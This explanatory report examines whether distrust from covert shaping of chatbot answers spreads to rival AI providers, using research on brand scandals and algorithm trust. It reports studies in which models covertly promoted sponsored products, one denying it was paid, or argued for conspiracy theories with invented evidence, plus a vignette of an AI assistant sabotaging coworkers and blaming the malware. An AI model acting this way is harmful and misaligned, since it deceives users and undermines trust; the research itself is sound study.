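# How users' suspicion of covert manipulation spreads across competing AI providers

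## What covert shaping of AI answers is, and why users cannot check for it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on computers controlled by the companies that offer them, called providers. Because a provider's systems handle every step between a user's question and the answer, the provider can change what the user receives. Covert shaping is a deliberate change to a model's answers that the provider does not disclose to the user it affects.

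Users sometimes come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a provider is covertly shaping its answers. Their distrust may stay with that provider or spread to its competitors. It could also send those competitors new customers, or make little difference because people already distrusted the whole industry. Which of these happens matters to competing providers that might jointly promise not to alter answers covertly, because a company has more reason to care about a rival's honesty if the rival's scandal would make both of them lose users.

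### The path of a request

When a user asks for a nine-day itinerary for Seoul, software on the provider's servers combines the request with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model processes along with the user's message. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), a paper on recovering such instructions from a model's outputs, notes that most web and app services add a hidden system prompt to set the model's role, style, tools and safety limits. Providers can change this prompt without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, contains a benign example. The new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and Anthropic largely fixed the problem by updating the system prompt on the claude.ai website.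 A provider could just as easily add a sentence telling the model to mention a particular booking site in travel plans, including the Seoul itinerary.

The next component is a classifier, usually a smaller model that sorts text into categories. Providers use classifiers to catch dangerous requests. Those on Fable 5 screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work on frontier AI development. A classifier only produces a signal, and the provider decides whether to refuse the request, pass it to another model, covertly add an instruction, or do nothing.

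Then the model computes an answer from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A provider can change the result by altering the weights in training or by making a serving-time intervention, which acts while the model is answering. Anthropic named three techniques when it first described its limits on Fable 5, in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted in a blog post. Prompt modification alters the text the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity as it computes, to push answers toward or away from some trait. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or adjusted weights, which the provider can switch on for some requests and off for others.

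Last, an output filter may scan the finished draft and block, trim or replace it. The user then sees an itinerary, possibly with a notice about which model wrote it, but that notice is also the provider's own statement.

The user could tell whether the provider had altered the itinerary only by comparing it with the one an unaltered model would have written, which nobody outside the company has. Asking again helps little because models choose their words partly at random, so two runs differ anyway. Comparing answers with a friend fails if the friend was never a target. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, points out that a provider could aim a conditional change at one demographic group, one political party or a single person, and could introduce or withdraw it quickly. Forethought concludes that outsiders would find such a change very hard to detect, so it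 looks to third-party verification in the longer run.

### What counts as covert shaping, and what only looks like it

Under this definition, shaping is covert if the provider meant to change the answers and did not tell the user. That includes a hidden instruction to keep replies short, which few people would call manipulation. A narrower definition would have to depend on motive or harm, but users can see neither, so they cannot tell an innocent hidden instruction from a self-serving one in the chat. The conference paper *Ads in AI Chatbots?* describes a financial motive, in which the provider earns money if the model recommends a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal one. Forethought adds that governments could pressure providers to alter answers, as they have pressured social media companies.

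People can also disagree about what counts as telling the user. Forethought wants disclosures to be prominent, and the test in the definition is whether the affected user knows. A paragraph deep inside a technical document of more than 300 pages mainly informs people who read such documents.

Several other things can look the same to users as covert shaping. The simplest is a bug in the serving software, which can cut answers short, garble them or send requests to the wrong model. This unintended damage may be as bad as what sabotage would have caused.

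A disclosed limit is deliberate, and the user knows about it. When a Fable 5 classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the app sends the request to an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) and tells the user. The developer API by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. The user may resent the weaker answer or the refusal, but can take the question elsewhere.

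Bias learned in training is harder to separate from covert shaping. A model can lean toward certain views or brands because its training text did, or flatter its users because training rewarded answers that agreed with them. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on what it calls hidden intentions in language models, stresses that covert influence can arise without deliberate misuse. A provider could also deliberately train a model to have a concealed aim, which would be covert shaping. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that such an aim in a model that governments use could make it overlook incriminating intelligence. Learned bias and a planted aim can produce identical sentences, and users cannot see the company decision that distinguishes them.

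Finally, models make mistakes and sometimes refuse or divert harmless requests. Chemists who probed Mythos 5 for dangerous abilities reported that it presented calculated figures with the same confidence whether it had sourced, estimated or invented them, and that only recalculating them independently showed which was which. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbots, makes the broader point that users struggle to challenge confident, coherent answers whose reasoning they cannot see. Anthropic acknowledged that, to launch sooner, it had prioritized robustness and coverage in the Fable 5 classifiers and would work on precision later. Some harmless questions will therefore trigger them, and a biology student who gets diverted three times in an evening could easily conclude that the company has singled her out.

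### Suspicion is a poor guide to manipulation

The Seoul request comes from an advertising system that Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan built to see what users would notice, described in *GenAI Advertising* (2024). The system placed an ad engine between a ChatGPT-style interface and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. The engine assigned each request a topic, built a profile of the user from the chat history, picked one of ten products at random and instructed the model to work it subtly into the reply. The study later appeared in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025).

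The 179 people in the final sample believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Each used one of two models with no ads, unlabeled ads, or ads with a "Sponsored" link, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and they rated the chatbot before being asked about advertising.

Between 67 and 88 percent of the people in the ad groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. People who got unlabeled ads from GPT-4o rated its answers more credible and helpful than did people who used GPT-4o without ads. Several assumed that names like Coursera and LinkedIn had come up because they are popular, mistaking planted recommendations for something the model had learned in training. In later slides, Tang and colleagues reported that only 51.7 percent noticed the ad label,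 and two people clicked on it. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it answered no.

Once people knew about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive, and the groups with the label trusted the chatbot less. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the ads made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse on many tasks, though many users preferred its answers. Each group had only about thirty people, and the chatbot carried no company's name, so the study cannot show how discovery would affect a real provider's reputation.

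A larger experiment with newer models also found that most participants did not notice covert promotion, and that some suspicion was misdirected. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog in which the researchers had randomly marked one title in five as sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles first, 22.4 percent chose one, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2 percent did. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored title, and only 14.6 percent reported noticing any bias.

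In two of the groups, the sponsored titles were listed first but not otherwise promoted. Going by the reported averages, about one in ten participants in these groups still suspected steering. They were right that the list was tilted, but only 24.4 percent of the titles they named as favored in the search group, and 37.6 percent in the chat group, were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues call both figures near chance, though the second is noticeably above it.

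The five models in that study came from five companies and did not differ significantly in how well they steered people. Someone who learns that one chatbot can do this has good reason to think that the others can too, though this doesn't establish whether the other companies would have their chatbots do it.

People's trust can even rise while they are being manipulated. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a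 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. More than a quarter of the claims it made in favor of the theories were false.

Before and after the conversation, participants also rated the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Trust rose by 0.52 points among the people the model had misled and by 0.37 among those it had corrected. The two groups judged the model to be about equally unbiased.

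The gap in trust is small, at 0.09 of a standard deviation. The second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, found a gap of the same size that was not statistically significant (p = .078). One sentence in the paper, pooling all four experiments, reports higher trust in the corrected group, but this contradicts the abstract and the separate results and is probably an error. The safest reading is that misleading people did not visibly reduce their trust. The researchers measured trust before they told anyone about the deception, so the results don't show how people react when they find out.

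Fact-checking would not have protected everyone either, because the model could mislead by choosing which true things to mention. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its claims for the conspiracy theories then averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy, but belief still rose by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect.

### Spillover, competitive gain and common cause

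If suspicion depends only loosely on what providers do to answers, much of it must come from other sources, such as a news story, other users' complaints, or a refusal that felt personal. Suspicion of this kind may extend beyond the company that prompted it.

Spillover is a loss of trust in one provider that lowers trust in others. For example, a diner who falls ill after eating oysters at one restaurant may avoid oysters everywhere. Competitive gain is the opposite, when rivals win trust or customers because one provider has lost its reputation. Drivers who learn that a garage pads its bills may switch to the one across the road. A common cause lowers trust in every provider at once, without distrust spreading from one to another, as when a wet summer leaves every strawberry stall at a market with watery fruit and shoppers avoid them all.

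Spillover and a common cause can be hard to tell apart in figures. If trust in two providers drops in the same month, either explanation fits equally well unless there is a comparison with people who never heard the news about the first company. Competitive gain can also be hard to interpret, since customers who need a chatbot may move to a rival without trusting it any more than before.

Questions about trust also differ in whether they measure provider-level trust, which is trust in a named company or its product, or industry-level trust, which is trust in AI companies as a class. The statement that Costello and colleagues used refers to technologies like ChatGPT, so a change in the score could reflect either. A person who is angry with one provider may also have that provider in mind when answering a question about "AI companies," which lowers the industry's score even though their opinion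 of the other companies has not changed. To see whether distrust has spread from one company to another, a researcher has to ask about the rivals by name.

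## Three views of how distrust moves between AI companies

Suppose a newspaper reveals that one provider, A, has been secretly telling its chatbot to favor a particular hotel-booking site. The article doesn't mention a second provider, B. After reading it, a person who uses B's chatbot might trust B less, or she might feel relieved to have picked the better company. Her opinion of B might also stay the same, because she never trusted either company. Each reaction can be reasonable, depending on what she already believes about the industry.

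### Spillover: if A did it, B could too

The usual psychological account of spillover is that people base a new judgment on an earlier one if the earlier one comes to mind easily (accessibility) and seems more informative than whatever else comes to mind (diagnosticity). Feldman and Lynch argued this in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement* (1988), which was about surveys, where one answer can shape the next. Roehm and Tybout applied the idea to brands in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006), with three experiments on when a scandal damages beliefs about competitors.

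The newspaper article can therefore hurt B only if readers think of B and take A's conduct as evidence about B. B would easily come to mind. *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* (Wang and Laufer, 2025) lists four things that link companies in people's minds: industry, type of organization, country of origin, and how companies present themselves to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies that sell general-purpose chatbots and promise to build them responsibly. The American Marketing Association (2017), summarizing a study of car brands, likewise notes that complaints about one brand are most likely to hurt others when the brands are dominant in the market or come from the same country.

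But B may come to mind only because it is the obvious alternative, so the argument for spillover depends mostly on diagnosticity. Wang and Laufer expect diagnosticity to be high for generative AI because people regard AI tools as much alike but expect human workers to differ. Their evidence is a set of cases. In one, Sports Illustrated published AI-generated articles under invented author names, which raised questions about other media companies. Most of these cases involve companies that use AI rather than provide it. Criticism spread in these cases, but Wang and Laufer did not measure how much trust the other companies lost.

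Management scholars have studied the same problem from the companies' side. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons." A provider that secretly sells recommendations keeps the revenue while its rivals share the damage to the industry's name, much as a boat that overfishes keeps its whole catch while every boat bears the loss of fish. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that this holds only if one firm's actions affect how people judge the others, so there would be no commons if outsiders could assess each firm separately.

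Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons why outsiders often judge firms together. Firms in an industry use similar technology and practices, so people take one as representative of the rest. Telling them apart also requires knowledge that outsiders lack or would find too hard to acquire. And people remember extreme events, so the worst company has an outsized effect on their impression of the group. The lack of knowledge is especially serious with AI, since users cannot check for covert manipulation. The economist Jean Tirole, whose theory Barnett and King build on, argued that new members of a group can also inherit a bad reputation from members who left long ago.

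B can also lose business without anyone thinking worse of it. When the US government couldn't establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee toward the cleanup. An employer that can't tell whether B shapes its answers might likewise ban every outside chatbot.

Because AI is unfamiliar, even a small incident could matter. Barnett and King cite research on risk perception suggesting that a deadly train wreck may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a minor accident at a nuclear waste site can cause a great deal because people take it as a sign of worse to come. In the chemical industry, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, seems to have made investors react more strongly to later, much smaller accidents. An average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about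 0.3 percent of their stock value before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent in the five years after it.

Forethought gives a technical reason to generalize suspicion of covert shaping from one provider to another. Providers publish documents that describe how they train their models to behave, but a serving-time intervention can override that training. A model trained to be impartial could start to favor one company or government whenever a classifier detected a relevant question, while the published training goals stayed the same. Forethought argues that a provider could hide this far more easily than a change to the goals. The argument starts from Anthropic's short-lived plan to degrade some Fable 5 answers without notice, which relied on techniques that other providers could also use.

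People who understand the technology already knew that company B could covertly manipulate its users, so an exposé of company A should change their opinion of B only if A's willingness to do it is evidence that B is willing too.

### Competitive gain: blame A and switch to B

The case for competitive gain starts from the fact that someone at A chose to put a hidden instruction to promote a booking site in the system prompt. A user can blame A for that choice without blaming companies that didn't make it.

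Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, distinguish two ways people explain a scandal. In isolated attribution, people trace it to something specific to the company. In systemic attribution, they trace it to the industry's norms, structure or regulation. Chang and Rim draw on the psychologist Harold Kelley, who proposed that people explain behavior partly by asking whether the same person has done it before and whether others do it too. A long record of hidden changes at A would suggest that the problem is specific to A, which protects B, while evidence that many providers do the same would hurt B. Chang and Rim's two experiments fit this pattern.

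They also point out that similarity between companies cannot by itself determine which way trust moves. People will most readily suspect the provider most like A, but A's customers can also switch to that provider most easily.

*When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes a study that found both effects. Naumovska and Lavie examined 242 publicly traded US software firms between 1991 and 2001, a period in which the Securities and Exchange Commission took 16 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. Over the three days around each announcement, the accused firm's stock fell about 31 percent relative to what investors would otherwise have expected, and its peers' stock fell about 2 percent on average. Peers lost more when their products were more similar to the accused firm's, but only up to a point, and those whose products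 overlapped almost completely with the accused firm's gained.

Only five or six of a typical firm's 76 or so rivals were similar enough to gain. Competing chatbots may be more like those few rivals than the rest, since people use them for many of the same tasks and can switch between them within minutes. But a rival's higher stock price shows that investors expected it to get more business, which can happen even if customers don't trust it.

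Market structure also affects whether a company's trouble hurts or helps its rivals. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that a bankruptcy lowered the stock value of the bankrupt company's competitors by 1 percent on average. *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, a study of what companies pay to borrow after a rival goes bankrupt, found that the damage is milder in concentrated industries, where the surviving companies can pick up market share. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found a similar pattern for accusations of fraud. Rivals gained in less competitive industries and lost in more competitive ones, and the spillover mattered more for rivals that were opaque to outsiders. A handful of AI providers dominate their market, which favors competitive gain, but they compete fiercely and users can't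 see into their systems, which favors spillover.

Rivals can encourage switching by advertising how they differ. Arway's master's thesis, *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (2019), describes two cases from 2017. During a New York taxi strike against President Trump's immigration restrictions, Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing, its extra charge when demand is high, at JFK airport. Many customers thought Uber was undermining the strike, deleted the app and moved to Lyft, which publicly opposed the restrictions and promised $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union. Later that year, after United Airlines forcibly removed a passenger from an overbooked flight, Southwest announced that it would stop overbooking.

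Customers could see those differences, but users can't check a provider's claim that its answers are unaltered. Advertising that claim may also remind them that the provider's chatbot works much like A's. The American Marketing Association advises companies that resemble a troubled rival to avoid comparisons. Behaving better may not be enough either. Yue and Ingram note that Nike, Gap and Starbucks faced a backlash over working conditions even though theirs were better than their peers', and that activists tend to target responsible companies because they expect these companies to give in.

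Rivals' competitive gain can also turn into spillover as more companies offend. Yue and Ingram describe research on American brewing in which a ban on alcohol in one state led to more breweries in neighboring states. When too many nearby states passed bans, the number of local breweries fell because the bans threatened the legitimacy of brewing. If one AI provider were exposed, its customers might similarly move to rivals, while the exposure of a third or fourth provider would make people doubt chatbots in general.

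### Common cause: the distrust was already there

The newspaper article might also change very little. Users know that providers need revenue, and every provider could earn some by selling recommendations. Some people dislike or fear AI for reasons unrelated to any one company, such as its effect on jobs. A person with these worries may distrust B as much before the article as after it.

Wang and Laufer cite research suggesting that, without clear ethical standards, many people assume companies will do whatever technology allows unless someone proves otherwise. They treat this as a reason to expect spillover, but it fits a common cause at least as well. Someone who already assumes that every provider shapes its answers learns little from proof that one does. Barnett and King argue more generally that if people already understand how prone a company is to an error, the error should give them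 no new information.

Distrust of this kind is easy to mistake for spillover. In one of Chang and Rim's experiments, some participants read that solar-panel companies commonly exaggerated their panels' efficiency, then read about a scandal at one of them. These participants were more inclined to expect similar problems elsewhere, but the article about the industry could have produced that expectation without the scandal. Spillover can also go undetected, because someone who has already given B the lowest score on a trust scale can't lower it after a scandal, even if she feels surer of her opinion.

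General distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from using chatbots or switching between them for a better price or model, so a provider can keep its customers after a scandal without keeping their trust. It is harder to explain, on the common-cause view, why people who trusted both companies lost faith in B when they read about A. The view also doesn't explain where the general distrust came from. Some of it may be left over from earlier scandals at social media companies, in which case spillover helped to create the common cause.

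### The same news, two different effects

A small calculation shows how the same exposé can harm B a lot or hardly at all. The figures are illustrative and are not estimates of how often real providers shape answers.

A user thinks there is a 30 percent chance that industry norms permit covert shaping. If they do, she thinks each provider does it with probability 60 percent. If they don't, she puts the probability at 10 percent. Once the norms are fixed, she treats each provider's decision as independent of the others. Her initial suspicion of B is therefore

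0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25, or 25 percent.

Her suspicion of A is the same. Then a reliable exposé shows that A has been shaping answers. This is more likely to happen if the norms are permissive, so she uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to raise the probability of permissive norms from 30 percent to

(0.30 × 0.60) / 0.25 = 0.72, or 72 percent.

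Her suspicion of B becomes

0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.46, or 46 percent.

She has learned nothing directly about B, but she has changed her mind about the industry in which B operates.

Another user also starts with a 30 percent chance of permissive norms but thinks that norms make little difference. He puts the probability of shaping at 32 percent if norms permit it and 22 percent if they don't. His suspicion of B also starts at 25 percent, but the exposé raises it only to about 26 percent, because he thinks companies mostly act independently. The two users differ in diagnosticity, which is how much they think they can infer about B from A's conduct.

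The rise in suspicion follows a simple formula. Let p be the initial probability that norms permit shaping, h and l the probabilities that a provider does it with and without such norms, and s the initial suspicion of each provider. Then

rise in suspicion of B = p(1 − p)(h − l)² / s.

Because the formula squares the gap between h and l, reducing the gap from 50 points to 10 makes the rise 25 times smaller. The term p(1 − p) captures part of the common-cause view. It approaches zero as a user becomes certain about the industry's norms, whether she thinks well or badly of them. With h and l kept at 60 and 10 percent, the results are:

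| Initial chance that norms permit shaping | Suspicion of B before the exposé | Suspicion of B after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| 30% | 25% | 46% |
| 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 90% | 55% | 59% |

The exposé raises distrust of B by 21 points for the user who was unsure and by only four for the user who was nearly convinced. The nearly convinced user still distrusts B more than the unsure user does.

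Spillover and switching can also occur together. The user whose suspicion of B rose to 46 percent now knows that A shapes its answers, so B is the safer choice even though she trusts it less than before. She needs further evidence to trust B more. Suppose reporters investigate B and find nothing, using methods that would expose half of the providers that shape answers and never accuse an innocent one. Her suspicion then falls to about 30 percent. To bring it below the original 25 percent, the methods would have to expose more than about 61 percent of offenders. Most investigations would fall well short of that, since outsiders would struggle to detect a hidden change aimed at a few users.

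### Four questions that divide the views

Users who see AI providers as one kind of company will easily hold A's offense against B. Those who use several chatbots and have an opinion of each are more likely to judge each provider separately.

Distrust may spread more when users see the manipulation as typical of AI companies. Users may regard two chatbots as nearly interchangeable and still see a hidden instruction as the choice of one company's management. Their guess about the motive probably matters. Any provider could have reason to hide an instruction in return for money from a booking site, but a chief executive's private feud gives other companies no reason to do the same.

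If users who distrust company A trust its rival B enough to switch, B can gain the users A loses. If they trust no rival that much, angry users may stay with A, give up chatbots, or move to B because they think it is no worse.

Only measurements taken before the scandal can show whether users already distrusted company A's rivals. If trust in company B was low beforehand and did not change, a common cause, such as general distrust of AI companies, is the better explanation. But if users trusted B until they learned what A had done, general distrust cannot explain the drop.

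## What research shows about blame passing from one AI or company to others

Researchers test whether people treat AI systems as one group by telling participants about an AI that did something wrong, then asking what they expect from other AIs. The main experiments don't mention any AI company, so they show how readily blame passes between systems but not whether users would hold one provider's conduct against another. Better evidence about companies comes from other industries, especially the scandal over Volkswagen's emissions software.

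### An AI that sabotages its coworkers

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, describe two online experiments with American participants. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant that does calculations, solves problems, searches for information and writes summaries. For about half of them the assistant was a chatbot, and for the rest it was a human. On the day of an important deadline, the assistant downloads software onto company equipment. In one version of the story the software is malicious, and the assistant installs it on purpose so that it can blame the damage for its own late work. This disrupts its coworkers' work, and many employees get a scolding for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant follows standard procedure to install specialized software and nothing unusual happens. (One passage of the paper puts the sample at 727,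 but the four groups add up to 720, which also matches the statistical tests.)

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to commit six kinds of immoral act, such as doing something illegal after an authority figure told it not to. They answered the same questions about chatbot assistants in general, or about personal assistants in general if they had read about a human. Other questions covered good deeds, such as saving someone at personal risk, and whether the assistant and its group deserved moral concern.

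People who had read about the sabotage expected chatbot assistants as a group to be more immoral, with an average rating of 3.93, compared with 2.74 among those who had read the harmless story. Judging by the reported standard errors, the difference is nearly 0.9 of a standard deviation, a large effect for a short story about a fictional chatbot. Ratings of human assistants rose slightly less, from 2.67 to 3.49, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = .07).

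The second experiment, with 684 people, made it harder to generalize from the assistant to its group. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, which a pilot study had found about midway between human-sounding names like Jordan and machine-like ones like XZ103. Instead of rating assistants, every participant rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows how much the sabotage raised expected immorality in each experiment.

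| Wrongdoer | Rise for the wrongdoer | Group | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot assistant | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 |
| Unnamed human assistant | 2.63 | Personal assistants | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 |

People judged the AI Ezal and the human Ezal about equally harshly, but only the AI damaged its group's reputation, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. Because participants had rated both groups, the researchers could also rule out that the sabotage story had lowered people's opinions of everyone.

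The double standard concerns only how far opinions moved. Even after the sabotage, participants considered AIs in general less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). Participants who read the harmless story already rated humans at 4.05, so they learned little from one more dishonest human. This resembles the common-cause view, in which a scandal adds little to a settled opinion. Opinions of AIs seem to have been less settled, and Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience with AIs to hold stable moral expectations of them.

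Manoli and colleagues' main explanation, which they offer tentatively because they did not test it, is that people see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. People know both kind and cruel humans, but few could say how one AI differs morally from another, so naming an AI does little to make it seem like an individual. The second experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them protected the humans. "Humans in general" is also a far broader category than "AIs in general." When the categories were similarly narrow, as in the first experiment, there was no clear double standard.

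The experiments also differ from a scandal at an AI provider. Participants rated the chance of immoral acts, which is related to trust but not the same, and they did so right after reading the story. The group they rated included the offender, so some of the increase may reflect their opinion of Ezal alone. The AI itself decided to do harm, whereas in covert shaping people at a company make that decision.

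### An AI that makes mistakes

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) comes closer to the case of two providers because its participants judged a second, separate system. Its 13 experiments, with 3,724 people in total, mostly concerned errors in government services. In one, participants read a news story, based on a real case, about Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong.

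On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 5.32 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.84 for the Kentucky employee. The researchers found a similar-sized gap when they used other benefits and other stories, both in a nationally representative sample and among people who had trained or worked in computing. They call the effect algorithmic transference.

Longoni and colleagues give the same explanation as the study of Ezal, that algorithms seem alike, but they also tested it. In one experiment, participants rated how similar they thought the algorithms or people doing this kind of work were. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the gap in expected errors. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference.

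In the next experiment, some participants also read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person fell from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. In a separate check, this forceful correction cut the perceived similarity of the algorithms from 5.34 to 2.63. Even so, the expected failure of the second algorithm fell only from 5.28 to 4.64.

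Cian told Darden Ideas to Action, a publication of the University of Virginia's business school, that people are wrong to generalize between states because their AI systems are very different. AI providers would find it harder to make that argument because commercial chatbots have more in common. The five models that Salvi and colleagues tested steered people about equally well. A provider could truthfully say that its management is different, but users can't verify that from its chatbot's answers.

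Longoni and colleagues' experiments lack a comparison group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much the first failure raised expectations of a second. Participants might have expected more errors from algorithms from the start. The researchers tried to limit this problem in several experiments by telling all participants that 35 to 40 percent of benefit calculations are wrong. The contractor experiment also counts against a simple dislike of algorithms as the explanation, because that dislike should have persisted after participants learned that algorithms differ.

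But general attitudes did matter. In a sample of 400 people, the gap between algorithms and humans appeared only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology, on which the average score was 3.41.

The results on willingness to use a service fit the common-cause view better than the headline finding does. In one experiment, 201 people who had children or were pregnant read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated benefits for poor families. They rated how likely they would be to apply for benefits in their own state if the state used the same kind of decision-maker. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, the average was 3.97 for an algorithm and 2.93 for a person. Only about 30 percent of this difference was associated with a greater expectation of errors. In two similar experiments, the share was about a quarter.

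An experiment on trust in another agency gave a similar result. Participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person that police in Allegheny County used to prevent child abuse. They rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police if those police used the same kind of decision-maker. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for an algorithm and 4.02 for a person. Expected errors again accounted for only about a quarter of the gap. The rest could come from a preference for a human in such matters, which participants may have had before they read about any failure.

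State agencies' algorithms do the same job, but Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, report that it did when participants in that study worked with several algorithms on forecasts and categorization. The proposed explanation is that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. That could hurt a provider whose product has nothing in common with the one that failed.

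This second-hand account gives no effect size and may be imprecise. Biswas and colleagues also write that participants in the Ezal research generalized "distrust" to all AI systems, although Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgments.

Biswas and colleagues tested a simpler form of carryover, between different tasks done by the same AI. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some of this difference may only reflect that some people are more optimistic across all tasks. A 10-point improvement in the assistant's actual performance on one task raised expectations for the next by only about 0.9 points. If so little carries over within one AI, a single disappointing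 answer from A's chatbot probably won't do much harm to B.

Participants also revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. In the earlier worked example, an exposé of company A raised an undecided user's suspicion of company B by 21 points. If people revise their suspicions by the same fraction as participants revised their estimates of accuracy, the rise would be closer to 10 points.

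### Cheated by a person, cheated by a machine

Most of these experiments on spillover between algorithms concern poor performance. Covert shaping is closer to betrayal, and the evidence that betrayal spills over between AIs is weaker. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas, summarizes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen with nearly 12,000 participants. In ten, people exchanged cash with a partner in an online game and later decided whether to trust a different partner. The other eleven described everyday situations, such as asking a coworker to keep a secret.

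People who had trusted someone untrustworthy were less willing to trust the next person, and their trust fell about twice as much as it rose after a good experience. Roberts gives two reasons. One is emotional, that people want to avoid another unpleasant experience. The other is that they group people together, so a passenger whose rideshare driver never shows up may become warier of rideshare drivers in general. But when the partner was an algorithm, participants' trust did not fall, even if the algorithm kept all their money. Roberts concludes that people don't see dealings with AI agents as social, and so don't lump the agents together.

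That is nearly the opposite of what Longoni and colleagues concluded. The difference may lie in what each team measured. A miscalculation by one program is a reason to expect miscalculations from another, however people feel about machines, whereas participants in the games had to decide whether to risk money after a loss. The Ezal experiments complicate this explanation, because Ezal did harm on purpose and participants still rated other AIs worse. However, those participants only read about the harm and had nothing at stake in their ratings.

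The disagreement matters less if users realize that people are behind covert shaping. A chatbot that secretly favors a booking site is following an instruction from someone at the company. A user who understands this may react as Roberts's participants did to a dishonest human, by trusting other people of the same kind less. Those people might well include the managers of rival providers. According to the McCombs School of Business summary, however, the studies were about trust in individuals, not organizations.

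### When people blame the company

People tend to look for a person or company to blame when an AI causes harm. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, which Manoli and colleagues describe, 513 participants judged decisions that put others at risk. When harm followed, they blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. Manoli and colleagues also cite research that found people blame a service robot less than the company that uses it. Longoni and colleagues cite similar work by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, in which consumers judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm.

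A provider caught covertly altering answers could therefore expect harsher treatment than one whose model made a mistake, but its rivals would not necessarily suffer more too. In an experiment with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues told participants that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, then asked how likely another of the same kind was to do so too. The average rating was 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand, and the last two did not differ significantly. Participants mostly attributed the brand's mistakes to human decisions, and the researchers argue that this is why they generalized less from one brand to another.

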